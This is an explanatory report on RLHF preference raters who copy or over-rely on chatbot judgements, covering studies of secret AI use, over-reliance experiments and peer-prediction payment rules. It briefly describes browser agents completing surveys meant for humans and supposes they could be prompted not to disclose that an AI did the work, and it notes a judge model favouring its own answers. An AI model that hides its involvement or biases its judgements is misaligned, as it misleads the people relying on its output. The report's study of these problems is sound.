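# Keeping human feedback raters working when an AI can do the rating for them

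## What do feedback raters do, and what counts as shirking when an AI can help?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Developers use it to make chatbots more helpful, more truthful or less harmful than training on raw text alone would. This report uses "raters" for the people who supply the judgements, who are also called annotators, labellers or contractors. In their most common task, the preference comparison, raters read two AI answers to the same prompt and say which is better.

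Most comparisons have no answer key, so a rater who pastes both answers into a chatbot and submits its choice can earn as much as one who thought hard. Economists and computer scientists have designed payment rules for work that nobody can check, mainly peer prediction, which scores a rater by how their answers relate to other raters' answers. The standard versions assume that whatever a rater knows about a task comes from working on it. A rater with a chatbot can learn about a task without working on it, which raises the question of how much of the theory still holds.

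### From comparisons to a reward model

The technique goes back to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). A learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and paying a person to score all of it would cost far too much. The 2017 method instead collects far fewer human judgements, trains a second model to predict them, and uses the predictions to train the learning system. In some domains, comparisons were easier for people to give than scores, and just as useful.

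For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The pairs trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r. The predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

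P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A gap of zero means the rater is equally likely to choose either answer, and a gap of about 1.4 means an 80% chance of choosing the higher-scoring one. Training adjusts the reward model until the gaps fit the choices that raters made. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get high scores. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, but they use the same labels. Either way, the chatbot goes on to write answers that no rater saw, so a mistake in the labels can affect far more than the items that were mislabeled.

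Raters today often have to write as well as rate. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, described hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and then rate and critique a set of candidate answers. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, three to five raters independently judged each pair of answers on a six-step scale and justified their ratings in a sentence or two. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part.

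### Why there is no answer key

A developer can run code or check a sum, but Wang and colleagues say that nobody can easily verify a story's creativity, pace or plot. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that a preference comparison typically has no "true label", because two raters may legitimately want different things. They treat a careful label as one random draw from the population's preferences. If 70% of people would prefer A, a careful rater picks A with probability 0.7, and one who picks B has made no error.

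Disagreement between raters is weak evidence that one of them is shirking. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers who compared summaries themselves agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and about 80% on the easiest. They agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Some of the original disagreement was presumably oversight rather than taste, though the researchers may instead have given way to each other in discussion.

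Effort makes a rating better than a guess, but even a careful rater's opinion may be much less stable than the word "preference" suggests. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people asked for a preference often answer without holding a view, or make one up on the spot. When they dropped the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed.

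### Help inside the tool, and help on the side

Sometimes the buyer of the labels supplies the AI. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to find faults in computer code, and put its comments into contractors' review forms before the contractors started. Contractors could keep, edit or delete each comment and add their own, and they often kept comments unchanged or deleted them. Writing a critique took a median of around fifty minutes, so contractors could have saved a lot of time by accepting the AI's comments without checking them. But a buyer who supplies the AI knows what it suggested on every item and can see how closely each rater followed those suggestions.

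A rater can also consult a model in secret. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said that people had lost their places for doing this. Mercor, which supplies such contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. One set of instructions bars reviewers from using AI-detection software, on the grounds that it is unreliable.

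Most of those clues appear in prose. A preference comparison may produce only a choice between A and B, and Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that text detectors are poorly suited to multiple-choice answers for that reason. Speed is still a clue, but a rater can hide it by waiting before clicking. The buyer does not know which model the rater used, with what prompt, or on which items. Contractors' anecdotes can't establish how often raters use AI this way, so it has to be measured.

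Projects differ on whether raters may use AI. Wang and colleagues encouraged web search but banned language models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, let raters consult leading chatbots and forbade only "full reliance" on them, leaving the rater responsible for the final judgement. Because consulting a chatbot can be part of doing the job diligently, shirking cannot be defined as using an AI.

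### What a copied label is worth

A small example shows the buyer's loss. Two answers, A and B, are equally likely in advance to be the one that the rater population would prefer on reflection. A rater who makes a real effort forms a careful judgement, which matches the preferred answer 80% of the time, and careful raters make mistakes independently of one another. An AI model's label also matches the preferred answer 80% of the time. The model's label is a "cheap signal", meaning information that a rater can get with almost no effort. Copying means submitting that label without forming a careful judgement, so everyone who copies submits the same label.

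The final assumption is that, once the preferred answer is fixed, the model's mistakes are independent of the raters' mistakes. Zhang and colleagues make the same assumption. This is a convenient starting point, but real people and models may well share tastes and blind spots.

Two careful raters in this example agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 when both are right, plus 0.2 × 0.2 when both are wrong). Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement of 72.6% among the raters who produced their training data and 77.3% among a separate group. The same arithmetic gives accuracies of about 84% and 87%, so the example's 80% is slightly low but roughly right.

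Suppose the buyer's own model has already labelled 100 comparisons, 80 of them correctly, but the buyer doesn't know which 80. A careful rater will agree with the model on about 68 comparisons, and 64 of those 68 labels (94%) will be right. On the other 32, the model and the rater are equally likely to be right, and the buyer knows to send those to another rater. A rater who copies the model will agree with it on all 100, of which 80 are right, so the buyer has paid for information it already had. If the buyer mistakes the copies for independent judgements, it will also believe the labels are 94% accurate when they are only 80% accurate.

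Individually, the copied labels are as accurate as the careful ones, but they aren't independent, and measuring accuracy alone won't reveal this.

The model's 20 errors meanwhile come back looking like human approval, and the reward model learns from them. Errors of this kind need not be random. Wang and colleagues mention that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model that earlier datasets used as a judge, favours its own answers and those of models trained to respond similarly. A buyer may not notice the damage downstream, either. When Wu deliberately corrupted training labels, it took between a sixth and a third of them to halve the reward signal, while the standard accuracy test hardly moved. (Deliberate corruption is cruder than copying a fairly good model, so the proportions won't carry over directly.)

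How much the loss matters depends on why the buyer wanted human raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. In the first, raters extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. A label copied from a model does little harm here if the model imitates the designers well, although the designers could have run the model themselves. In the second, raters supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, and a copied label adds no evidence to what the model already gave. In the third, raters hold a kind of authority, as a representative sample of the public with a say in how the system behaves. A copied label fails completely in this role, however accurate it is, because no member of the public chose it.

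Copied labels can be very accurate. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI and a pool of online raters fact-check sentences written by Google's Gemini model, and scored both against the judgements of high-quality raters. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%, so a typical rater in that study would have been more accurate by copying the AI, and models have become stronger since. But on the 280 sentences (of 1,918) where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, against 71.3% for the majority vote of the human raters. A sensible buyer would send those sentences to people, and a rater who copied the AI on them would return the weaker answer. This loss of accuracy can be measured because fact-checking has an answer key, but a buyer would have trouble detecting it in preference comparisons.

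### Shirking, persuasion and real help

Suppose three raters all submit the model's answer. The first never read the two candidates. The second read them closely, but found the AI's explanation convincing and accepted its mistake. The third had a chatbot run the code in both answers, saw one of them crash, and chose the other. The buyer sees the same choice from all three and can't tell from it how each rater made it.

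Only the rater who never read the candidates was shirking, meaning withholding the effort the pay was meant to buy. Copying is one way to shirk, but there are older ways that don't involve AI. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox of sometimes shirking by choosing at random, and sometimes picking the worst answer on purpose, which is sabotage.

The rater who went along with the AI's mistake did the work and still got the wrong answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. This harm is called over-reliance, which means doing worse with AI help than without it on items the AI gets wrong, whether or not the rater is shirking. Jain and colleagues found over-reliance when they showed raters the AI's reasoning and verdict. When they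 showed only search results and quoted evidence, raters did better on items the AI had got right (79.3%, against 71.3% without help) and no worse on items it had got wrong (64.0% against 61.5%, within the noise).

Running the code is help that a buyer should want. Liu and colleagues at Skywork compared ways of having people clean up training data for a reward model. Raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points, while the full protocol, which included search engines and chatbots, raised it by 3.2. In a separate comparison, cleaning by language models alone added 0.1 points and cleaning by people added 2.3. These results come from one team using the AI judges of 2025, but they fit the idea that the tools helped most when a person was still judging.

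Shirking can be hard to tell apart from being persuaded by the AI. Checking a plausible explanation takes work, and a rater may stop checking early because the AI is usually right. Jain and colleagues cite research that treats over-reliance as a rational trade-off between accuracy and effort. A workable test is whether better pay for careful work would have changed the rater's label. If so, the problem is incentives, and a payment rule could help. A rater whom the AI has honestly convinced will submit the same label whatever the pay, so the remedy in that case is to change what the tool displays.

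### Effort, pay and equilibrium

Effort cost is the time and attention that careful rating takes, expressed in money. In their model of rater pay, Liu and colleagues call the resulting problem moral hazard, because the company wants quality it cannot observe and the rater bears the cost of producing it. The careless rater in their model flips a coin. One of their proposed checks shows the same comparison twice to see whether the two labels match, and a coin-flipper fails it half the time. A rater who copies the AI is harder to catch, because the copier in the running example is right 80% of the time and passes the repeat check whenever the AI gives the same answer twice.

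Raters can also work carefully on some items and copy or guess on the rest, which Zhang and colleagues call a "naive strategy." They contrast this with elaborate schemes in which a rater does the work and then blends the result with the AI's answer, which they consider impractical for someone who only wants to save effort.

How much a rater gains from each strategy depends on what the other raters do. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no rater gains by changing theirs alone. The simplest rule a buyer might try is to pay two raters a dollar each whenever their labels match. Let c be the effort of one careful judgement, measured in money. If both raters work carefully, each expects 68 cents minus c. If one switches to copying the model, the model's label still matches the other rater's careful judgement 68% of the time, so the copier expects 68 cents without the effort. Careful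 work by both is therefore not an equilibrium, however small c is. If both copy the same model, their labels always match and each earns the full dollar. A rater who alone returned to careful work would expect only 68 cents minus c, so copying by both is an equilibrium, and it pays better than honest work. Raising the prize to ten dollars multiplies every payment by ten, but the copier still comes out ahead in each comparison.

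## How often do raters copy, and what is lost when they lean on the model?

Raters who are paid for matching labels earn more by copying than by working honestly. It is hard to find out how many do copy, because those who do have a reason to hide it. The harm from relying on an AI is easier to measure, because an experimenter can supply the AI and use questions with known answers. In several such experiments, raters caught far fewer of the AI's mistakes when they could see its judgments.

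### Counting secret use

Estimates of secret AI use come mostly from written answers. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise texts. Using a trained classifier and a log of keystrokes, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. The figure is now mostly of historical interest, because ChatGPT was less than a year old at the time and chatbots summarise well. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reviews it along with several later estimates, including an online survey in which 34% of participants admitted using AI.

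Xu and Malkin also ran their own experiments, with 250 people in July and August 2025. The task was an ordinary survey about drones and privacy, with multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Scripts on the page recorded keystrokes, pasted text and switches to other tabs. Xu and Malkin flagged participants who copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open-ended question, or who admitted at the end to using AI. On Prolific, a recruitment platform popular with academics, they flagged 8% of the people who took the plain five-minute version, and on Mechanical Turk they flagged 83.7%.

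Each group had about 50 people, so the Prolific figure is based on only four participants and is consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 19%. The problem with the Mechanical Turk figure is that some participants may have been coordinating, since about 41% came from closely related internet addresses. Xu and Malkin also suspect that some who admitted to using AI were actually clicking at random. Researchers had complained about the platform's data quality well before chatbots existed.

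The rate differed tenfold between two platforms on the same survey, so no single rate is likely to carry over to feedback raters. Contractors like those Cox interviewed have a continuing job to lose, unlike someone taking a $1.25 survey, and they work for much longer stretches. Xu and Malkin flagged only 2% of participants in a longer survey on Prolific, but that survey took ten minutes, so the result is weak evidence of what people do in their sixth hour of comparing chatbot answers.

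A survey of researchers gives another angle. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, heard from 155 of them, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI use in their data. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, who may be better at spotting it or may simply have run more studies. These figures count researchers who noticed something, and could sit alongside almost any rate of copying among the workers. (Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of this very survey.)

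Of the 44, 28 cited unusually fast completion as a sign of AI use, and the reviewers Cox described also look for it. Xu and Malkin found no support for this. The participants they suspected took longer, with a median of about ten minutes against about six for everyone else, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Asking people not to, and making it harder

In a follow-up to their first study, Veselovsky and colleagues tested ways to deter AI use, including asking people not to use it, disabling copy and paste, and showing the text as an image. According to Xu and Malkin's summary, these measures reduced estimated use but did not eliminate it.

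Xu and Malkin tried two of the same measures on Prolific. They opened the survey with a page explaining that they wanted the real opinions of real people, and they asked participants to agree to answer without AI. The number of people flagged fell from four to none, which is encouraging but could easily be due to chance.

The researchers disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk. Their usual test for AI use depended on pasting, so they read each response instead and judged that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI. That is far below 83.7%, even allowing for the change of method. But 29.4% of responses were now junk, such as a bare "yes" to an open-ended question, or "traffic jam" as an opinion on data policy. Another 13.7% had no keystroke data, which suggests that some people had tampered with the scripts.

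So a buyer can make AI harder to use and still not get careful judgement. Some people who would have pasted an AI's paragraph apparently typed one word instead, and the AI's paragraph may well have been the better answer. A buyer who wants effort has to reward it, and AI use is at best a rough sign of low effort.

Researchers seem to be improvising their responses to participants' AI use. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, about two thirds of those who had seen AI use and taken precautions had warned participants against it, and about a third had disabled copy and paste. Ten respondents had taken no precautions, and half of them were unsure what to do.

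### When the answer is a single click

In a preference comparison, a rater chooses A or B without pasting anything, so Xu and Malkin's best signal is unavailable. Tab switching can still be tracked. When they treated anyone who switched tabs at least once per open-ended question as an AI user, the result agreed with their main test for 79.9% of participants. Calling everyone honest would have agreed for 77%, because the main test flagged only 46 of the 199 participants. Tracking tab switches would also miss a rater who photographs the screen with a phone.

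None of these studies measured secret copying on preference comparisons, and Xu and Malkin say they don't know whether their participants used AI on the multiple-choice questions. Their one clue is a multiple-choice comprehension question that followed an explanatory paragraph. Current versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of the suspected AI users did, compared with 90.9% of the other participants. If the suspected users had been copying a chatbot's answer, they should have done better. Xu and Malkin guess that some people used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest without paying attention.

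If so, asking a chatbot still took too much effort. A worker has to move the question into another window and read the reply, while a random click takes a second. This may not carry over to feedback work, partly because nearly all of the suspected users came from Mechanical Turk. A preference comparison can also involve two long answers that take minutes to read, so a rater saves more time by asking a chatbot. Random clicking is also easier for a buyer to catch, which gives a rater who wants to keep the job a reason to prefer copying.

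Browser agents, which are AI systems that operate web pages for the user, can also remove the remaining inconvenience. Xu and Malkin saw no sign of them in their 2025 data, so in February 2026 they ran three commercial agents on the survey themselves, 270 times in all. When the agents were told simply to fill in the plain version, Perplexity's finished all ten times, Claude's finished five times out of ten, and Gemini's never finished. When the survey asked for answers without AI, Claude's agent refused on all 30 attempts, but Perplexity's still finished seven times out of 30.

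The agents that finished nearly always disclosed that an AI had filled in the survey. But they were running on default settings and short prompts, and a rater whose income depends on it could write a prompt that stops the agent from disclosing this. Commercial agents' refusals do deter raters for now, but the buyer doesn't control whether the agents refuse.

### What a visible verdict does

When the buyer supplies the AI and the test items have known answers, the buyer can separate the items the AI got right from those it got wrong and measure how its help affected the ratings in each group.

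Jain and colleagues did this for fact-checking sentences where the AI was unsure, with ten separate groups of raters averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided. The others saw different parts of the AI's output: its search results, the quotes it had selected as evidence, its reasoning about each claim, its verdict, and its confidence in the verdict. One of these groups saw a "debate", meaning two complete outputs arguing for opposite verdicts.

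Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right on 86% of the sentences the AI had got right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. Their overall accuracy was 69.8%, which implies that they were right on about 45% of the sentences the AI had got wrong, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters. The gain and the loss nearly cancelled, so their overall accuracy was not significantly better than the unaided group's 67.3%. Adding the AI's confidence did not prevent over-reliance, and showing a verdict with a confidence figure but no reasoning also caused it. Raters over-relied on the AI even though the display warned them in several places that it could be misleading.

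The version with only search results and quoted evidence was the exception. It helped when the AI was right and did no harm when the AI was wrong. A quote can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it, and raters have to draw their own conclusion because the screen doesn't show one to copy. The debate and the search results without selected quotes neither helped nor hurt. Jain and colleagues think that raters may have ignored both. That seems plausible for the debate, which put twice as much text on the screen as any other version.

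Jain and colleagues used the AI's answer where it was confident and a majority vote of evidence-assisted raters where it wasn't. This combination was 91.3% accurate on the whole dataset, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

The benefit didn't last into a later round, when the raters had more practice and their unaided accuracy on the difficult sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Showing evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Skilled raters had less to learn from the AI but could still be misled by it, which is a problem for buyers, who mostly want to keep skilled raters. The AI was a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model, and a stronger assistant might help practised raters more.

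### The corrections that go missing

Jain has since led two follow-up studies on a wider range of tasks. Agreement among the three studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected teams would be, although the studies used different models and displays.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran the larger of the two studies, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, which included cultural knowledge questions, deceptive chatbot messages, unsafe plans for household robots, and 800 preference comparisons. For each item, they took the most common answer among three raters, which they call the committee's answer. They did this once with unaided raters and once with each of two kinds of help.

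In the first kind, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. The candidates appeared in random order, and raters could not see the model's top choice or its confidence. In the second kind, Gemini 3 Flash broke the question into subtasks, filled in the ones it was confident about, and left the rater to edit those and answer the rest.

Overall accuracy barely changed. Unaided committees were right on 62.5% of items, committees with candidate answers on 61.7%, and committees with subtasks on 64.5%. But on the items Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, committee accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidate answers. On the items Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks. Gains on the items the models got right offset these losses.

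A buyer who already has the model's answer mostly wants people for the items it got wrong. The number of errors that a committee could correct, out of every 100 items, is

100 × P(model wrong) × P(committee right, given that the model is wrong)

Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items. Unaided committees could therefore correct 34.7 × 0.367 = 12.7 errors per 100 items, and committees with candidate answers could correct 34.7 × 0.206 = 7.1. Nearly half of the useful corrections disappeared while headline accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. A buyer who tracked only accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. (Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that models find hard, so there are more errors to correct here than in most rating work.)

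The effect of help varied widely by task. On factual questions that called for a web search, candidate answers reduced committee accuracy by 26.3 points. Unaided committees got about 80% of these questions right, presumably because many raters looked things up. The assistant had no access to search, but it seems that a plausible name from it was enough to stop some raters from checking. On a set of questions about when to treat demographic groups differently, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

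### What happened on preference comparisons

The 800 preference comparisons are the closest match to ordinary feedback work. Each came from a real conversation in which the user had picked one of two replies, and Shi and colleagues counted a rater as correct for picking the same one. On the half of the items held back for testing, unaided committees matched the user 46.1% of the time and Sonnet 53.4%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing. The "right" answer was one person's taste, and the raters could not see the earlier conversation that had informed it.

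A more useful measure is how far raters moved towards the model. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong and the correct one was also on the list. Raters who picked from the list chose the correct candidate only 16% of the time, and so went with the model's favourite about 84% of the time, even though it wasn't labelled as the favourite.

Some of that agreement would have happened anyway, because people and models can favor the same answers and make the same mistakes. Unaided committees also agreed with Sonnet on nearly two thirds of the test pairs it got wrong. One figure counts individuals and the other committees, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the rationales had an effect.

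For example, one user asked about the harmful effects of music and got two replies that made the same four points. One reply ended by asking whether these resembled what the user had seen in a movie, and the other had a generic introduction and conclusion. The user preferred the reply that mentioned the movie, as did all three unaided raters. Sonnet's rationale included the objection that the question seemed "out of place without prior context", and all three raters who saw it chose the generic reply. Gemini's subtasks included the same objection, with the same result.

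The movie had presumably come up earlier in the conversation, but none of the raters could see that part, and the objection was sensible given what they could see. Shi and colleagues accept that this case can't establish a reasoning error. Still, the buyer got the model's opinion three times instead of three independent opinions.

### How much weight the comparisons can bear

Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational. They collected the unaided and assisted ratings in separate Prolific studies, and their records don't show random assignment to conditions. Some groups were also very small. Only 11 people supplied all the unaided ratings for the 640 robot-safety items, compared with 43 for the subtask version. If those 11 were unusually careful, the assistance would look less helpful than it was.

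Of the instructions that Shi and colleagues checked, only the robot-safety ones told raters not to use outside help. Nobody knows how many of the "unaided" raters used a chatbot. If some did, their errors would already resemble a model's, and the true harm from showing raters an AI's answer would be larger than the measured harm.

Shi and colleagues also sorted the items by whether the model was wrong when it answered alone, but raters sometimes saw different advice. On the factual and cultural questions, the model could search the web when it answered alone but not when it was helping a rater. Still, the losses appeared with both models and both displays, and they are similar in size to those Jain and colleagues found in a tighter design.

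The third study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found a milder effect. Raters saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, on items where that model was least confident. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the improvement came on items the model had got right. On items it had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be noise.

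Xu and colleagues call this overreliance because the help did so little where people most needed it. It isn't overreliance in the sense used here, because raters did no worse with the AI than without it. They also had few correct answers that the AI could lead them to abandon. Xu and colleagues' published figures imply that unaided raters were right on only about 19% of the items that the model got wrong, whereas Jain and colleagues' raters started from 61.5%.

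The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, between unaided raters and raters with help.

| Study | What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quoted evidence | +8.0 | +2.5 (within noise) |
| Jain and colleagues | Evidence, reasoning and verdict | about +15 | about −16 |
| Shi and colleagues | Up to three candidate answers with rationales | +7.3 | −16.1 |
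| Shi and colleagues | Subtasks, mostly filled in | +11.5 | −14.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | Two candidate answers with explanations | +17.4 | +5.3 (within noise) |

Offering several candidates doesn't seem to have worked very well as a way to keep raters thinking. Xu and colleagues found that raters anchored on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was correct. When Shi and colleagues shuffled the order, their raters still gravitated to the model's favourite. Two displays in the table helped when the AI was right and showed no sign of doing harm when it was wrong. One was Xu and colleagues' pair of candidates, though their raters had few right answers to lose. The other was Jain and colleagues' display of search results and evidence without a conclusion, but that result comes from one task and went away with practice.

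Xu and colleagues also tried subtasks. They saw no similar imbalance between items the model got right and items it got wrong, but they describe the display in one place as including the AI's proposed answers and in another as hiding them, so it is hard to know whether the subtasks themselves or the hiding of answers explains the result. On the deception items, subtasks failed completely. When asked to break up a conversation that might contain a deceptive assistant, the model produced subtasks about the conversation's topic, such as gardening, and raters were never asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

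### Laziness or persuasion?

A payment rule might fix laziness but not persuasion. The studies above measured how often raters ended up with the wrong answer, so it's hard to tell whether those raters were lazy or the model had persuaded them.

The previous section proposed testing whether better pay for careful work would have changed the label. Jain and colleagues came close to running this test when they repeated three of their conditions with a bonus, equal to a full hour's pay, for raters who completed at least six ratings and got 80% of them right. The bonus seems to have made raters try somewhat harder, since they slowed down by about the same amount in each condition. Unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences that the AI had got wrong also rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, though that result only just reached statistical significance. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still over-relied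 on the AI, even though they slowed down too.

This seems to point to persuasion, since people spent longer and were still misled. It also conflicts with earlier research, cited by Jain and colleagues, in which bigger rewards reduced over-reliance. But the bonus paid for accuracy, so a rater who believes the AI is usually right could reasonably try to earn it by agreeing with the AI, and a larger bonus would give that rater more reason to copy.

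Basic pay also matters. Jain and colleagues paid by the hour, so their raters had little to gain from rushing. Contractors paid a fixed amount per comparison have a much stronger motive to shirk, and these results may understate how much they would shirk. Shi and colleagues paid a flat $15 for a session they expected to last an hour, which does reward finishing early.

Every form of help that Jain and colleagues tried made raters slower on average, which would be surprising if the raters were copying to save time. But a minority could still have been doing so, and the individual cases that Shi and colleagues describe are mixed.

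In one case, an assistant's answer presumed that the user was male, and the assistant then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters correctly called this deceptive, after 22 to 50 seconds. Of the three raters who saw candidate answers, two got it wrong, and one of the three spent only nine seconds on the item. In another case, raters had to choose between two replies to a worried writer. All three raters given Gemini's subtasks switched to the model's choice, and they took 57 to 347 seconds, compared with 27 to 80 seconds for the unaided raters. Nearly all of the subtasks restated the model's preference, so a rater who worked through them carefully would have reached the same choice.

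In a third case, a trading program bought shares after insider tips and then sent its manager a report that disclosed the tips. The three unaided raters correctly said that the report wasn't deceptive. The three who were given candidate answers all said that it was, but with less confidence than the unaided raters had in the correct answer. Shi and colleagues write that they "doubted and deferred anyway". If they still had doubts, they weren't fully persuaded, and they may not have been idle either. Perhaps they assumed that the AI knew better, or settling the doubt would have taken more work than the item seemed worth. If the work was the reason, better pay might have helped.

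### An experiment that could tell them apart

Separating these explanations would require an experiment that assigns raters at random and varies the pay and the AI help independently. The experimenter would tell all raters at the start that the AI is right on only half of the items, and could make this true by selecting its mistakes or planting some. On a two-way choice, copying the AI would then be no more accurate than tossing a coin. Half of the raters would get a flat fee, and the other half would get a substantial payment for each correct answer. Both groups would have the same reason to distrust the AI, so any copying that disappears under the higher pay was shirking. Any that remains is more likely to be persuasion.

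The help would vary too. Some raters would see only a verdict, which is easiest to copy and offers no argument that could persuade them. Others would see the verdict with its reasoning. Jain and colleagues have data comparing the two, but they didn't vary pay. Their estimate of the harm from a verdict alone was small enough to be noise, and their estimate for a verdict with reasoning was roughly twice as large or more. This suggests that the arguments cause some of the harm, though laziness may also contribute.

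Another group would record their own answer before seeing anything from the AI, and could then revise it. Shi and colleagues recommend trying this to help raters, because earlier research found that it can reduce over-reliance. It would also be a good way to measure whether raters do any work themselves. A rater who starts with the right answer and abandons it after reading the AI's argument has plainly done some work, while one whose first answers are no better than guesses, and who then always adopts the AI's, probably hasn't.

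All of this needs items with known answers, which preference comparisons don't have. An experimenter could still measure how much the AI steers raters by telling a random half of them that the AI prefers A and the other half that it prefers B, with a matching argument for each, and then comparing the two groups' labels. But the experimenter couldn't offer the higher pay for correct answers, because that requires a way to score labels without known answers.

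## How can raters be scored when nobody knows the right answer?

A buyer without an answer key can still compare one rater's answers with another's, and peer prediction bases pay on those comparisons. The obvious version pays for matching answers, but a rater can exploit it by copying a chatbot's answers. Paying for matches also has problems that predate chatbots, and attempts to fix them led to better rules. This explanation of those rules first assumes that no rater can consult an AI, so each can only judge a task carefully or answer without looking at it.

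### Paying for agreement

Paying people for matching answers is called "output agreement". Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in 2004 in a computer game that collected labels for images. Two randomly matched players saw the same picture and scored if they typed the same word. Lehmann points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2025) that players in such a game do best by guessing what most people would say. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

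The problem is worse when one rating is much more common than the other. Suppose raters judge whether a chatbot's responses are harmful, and 10 in every 100 are. If careful raters are right 80% of the time, each will flag 8 of the 10 harmful responses and, by mistake, 18 of the 90 harmless ones. Only 8 of those 26 flagged responses are harmful, so a careful rater who has flagged a response can expect another careful rater to agree only 38% of the time. The first rater is more likely to match the second by saying "harmless", so honest reporting isn't an equilibrium.

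Raters can score even higher by skipping the reading. Two honest, careful raters match 68% of the time, but a rater who always says "harmless" matches a careful one 74% of the time. If both raters always say "harmless", they match every time.

One repair is to pay raters more when they match on a rare answer. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes such a rule, the peer truth serum, as a generalisation of output agreement. In a simple version, the buyer divides the prize by the answer's frequency, so with a one-dollar prize a match on "harmful" pays $3.85 (1/0.26) and a match on "harmless" pays $1.35 (1/0.74). A rater who has judged an answer harmful now expects $1.48 for saying so and 83 cents for saying "harmless". But if the buyer fixes these prices in advance, raters who all say "harmful" every time collect $3.85 a task, compared with $1.17 for honest work. Recalculating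 the frequencies from the raters' own answers removes that extra pay, but this requires many answers.

### Turning an answer into a forecast

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser gave peer prediction its name in 2005. Under their method, the buyer treats each rater's answer as a forecast of what another rater will say, and pays for the quality of the forecast. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, set out the details. The payment uses a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that pays a forecaster most, on average, for stating the probability they actually believe. One example is the Brier rule. If the forecast gave probability q to what actually happened, the forecaster receives

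1 − 2(1 − q)²

In the harmfulness example, a rater who says "harmful" is in effect forecasting a 38% chance that the next careful rater will say "harmful", while a rater who says "harmless" is forecasting a 22% chance. The buyer works out these forecasts, so the raters don't have to think about probabilities. A rater who has judged an answer harmful expects a score of 0.53 for saying so and 0.47 for saying "harmless". A rater who has judged it harmless expects 0.66 for saying so and 0.60 for saying "harmful". If the other raters are honest, a rater now expects to score highest by being honest too, even when they expect to be in the minority.

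However, the buyer has to know the 38% and the 22% before the work starts. That requires knowing the prior, which here means how common each judgement is and how strongly one rater's judgement predicts another's. A buyer might estimate the prior for a task that has run unchanged for years, but is unlikely to know it for comparisons between answers from a chatbot still in training.

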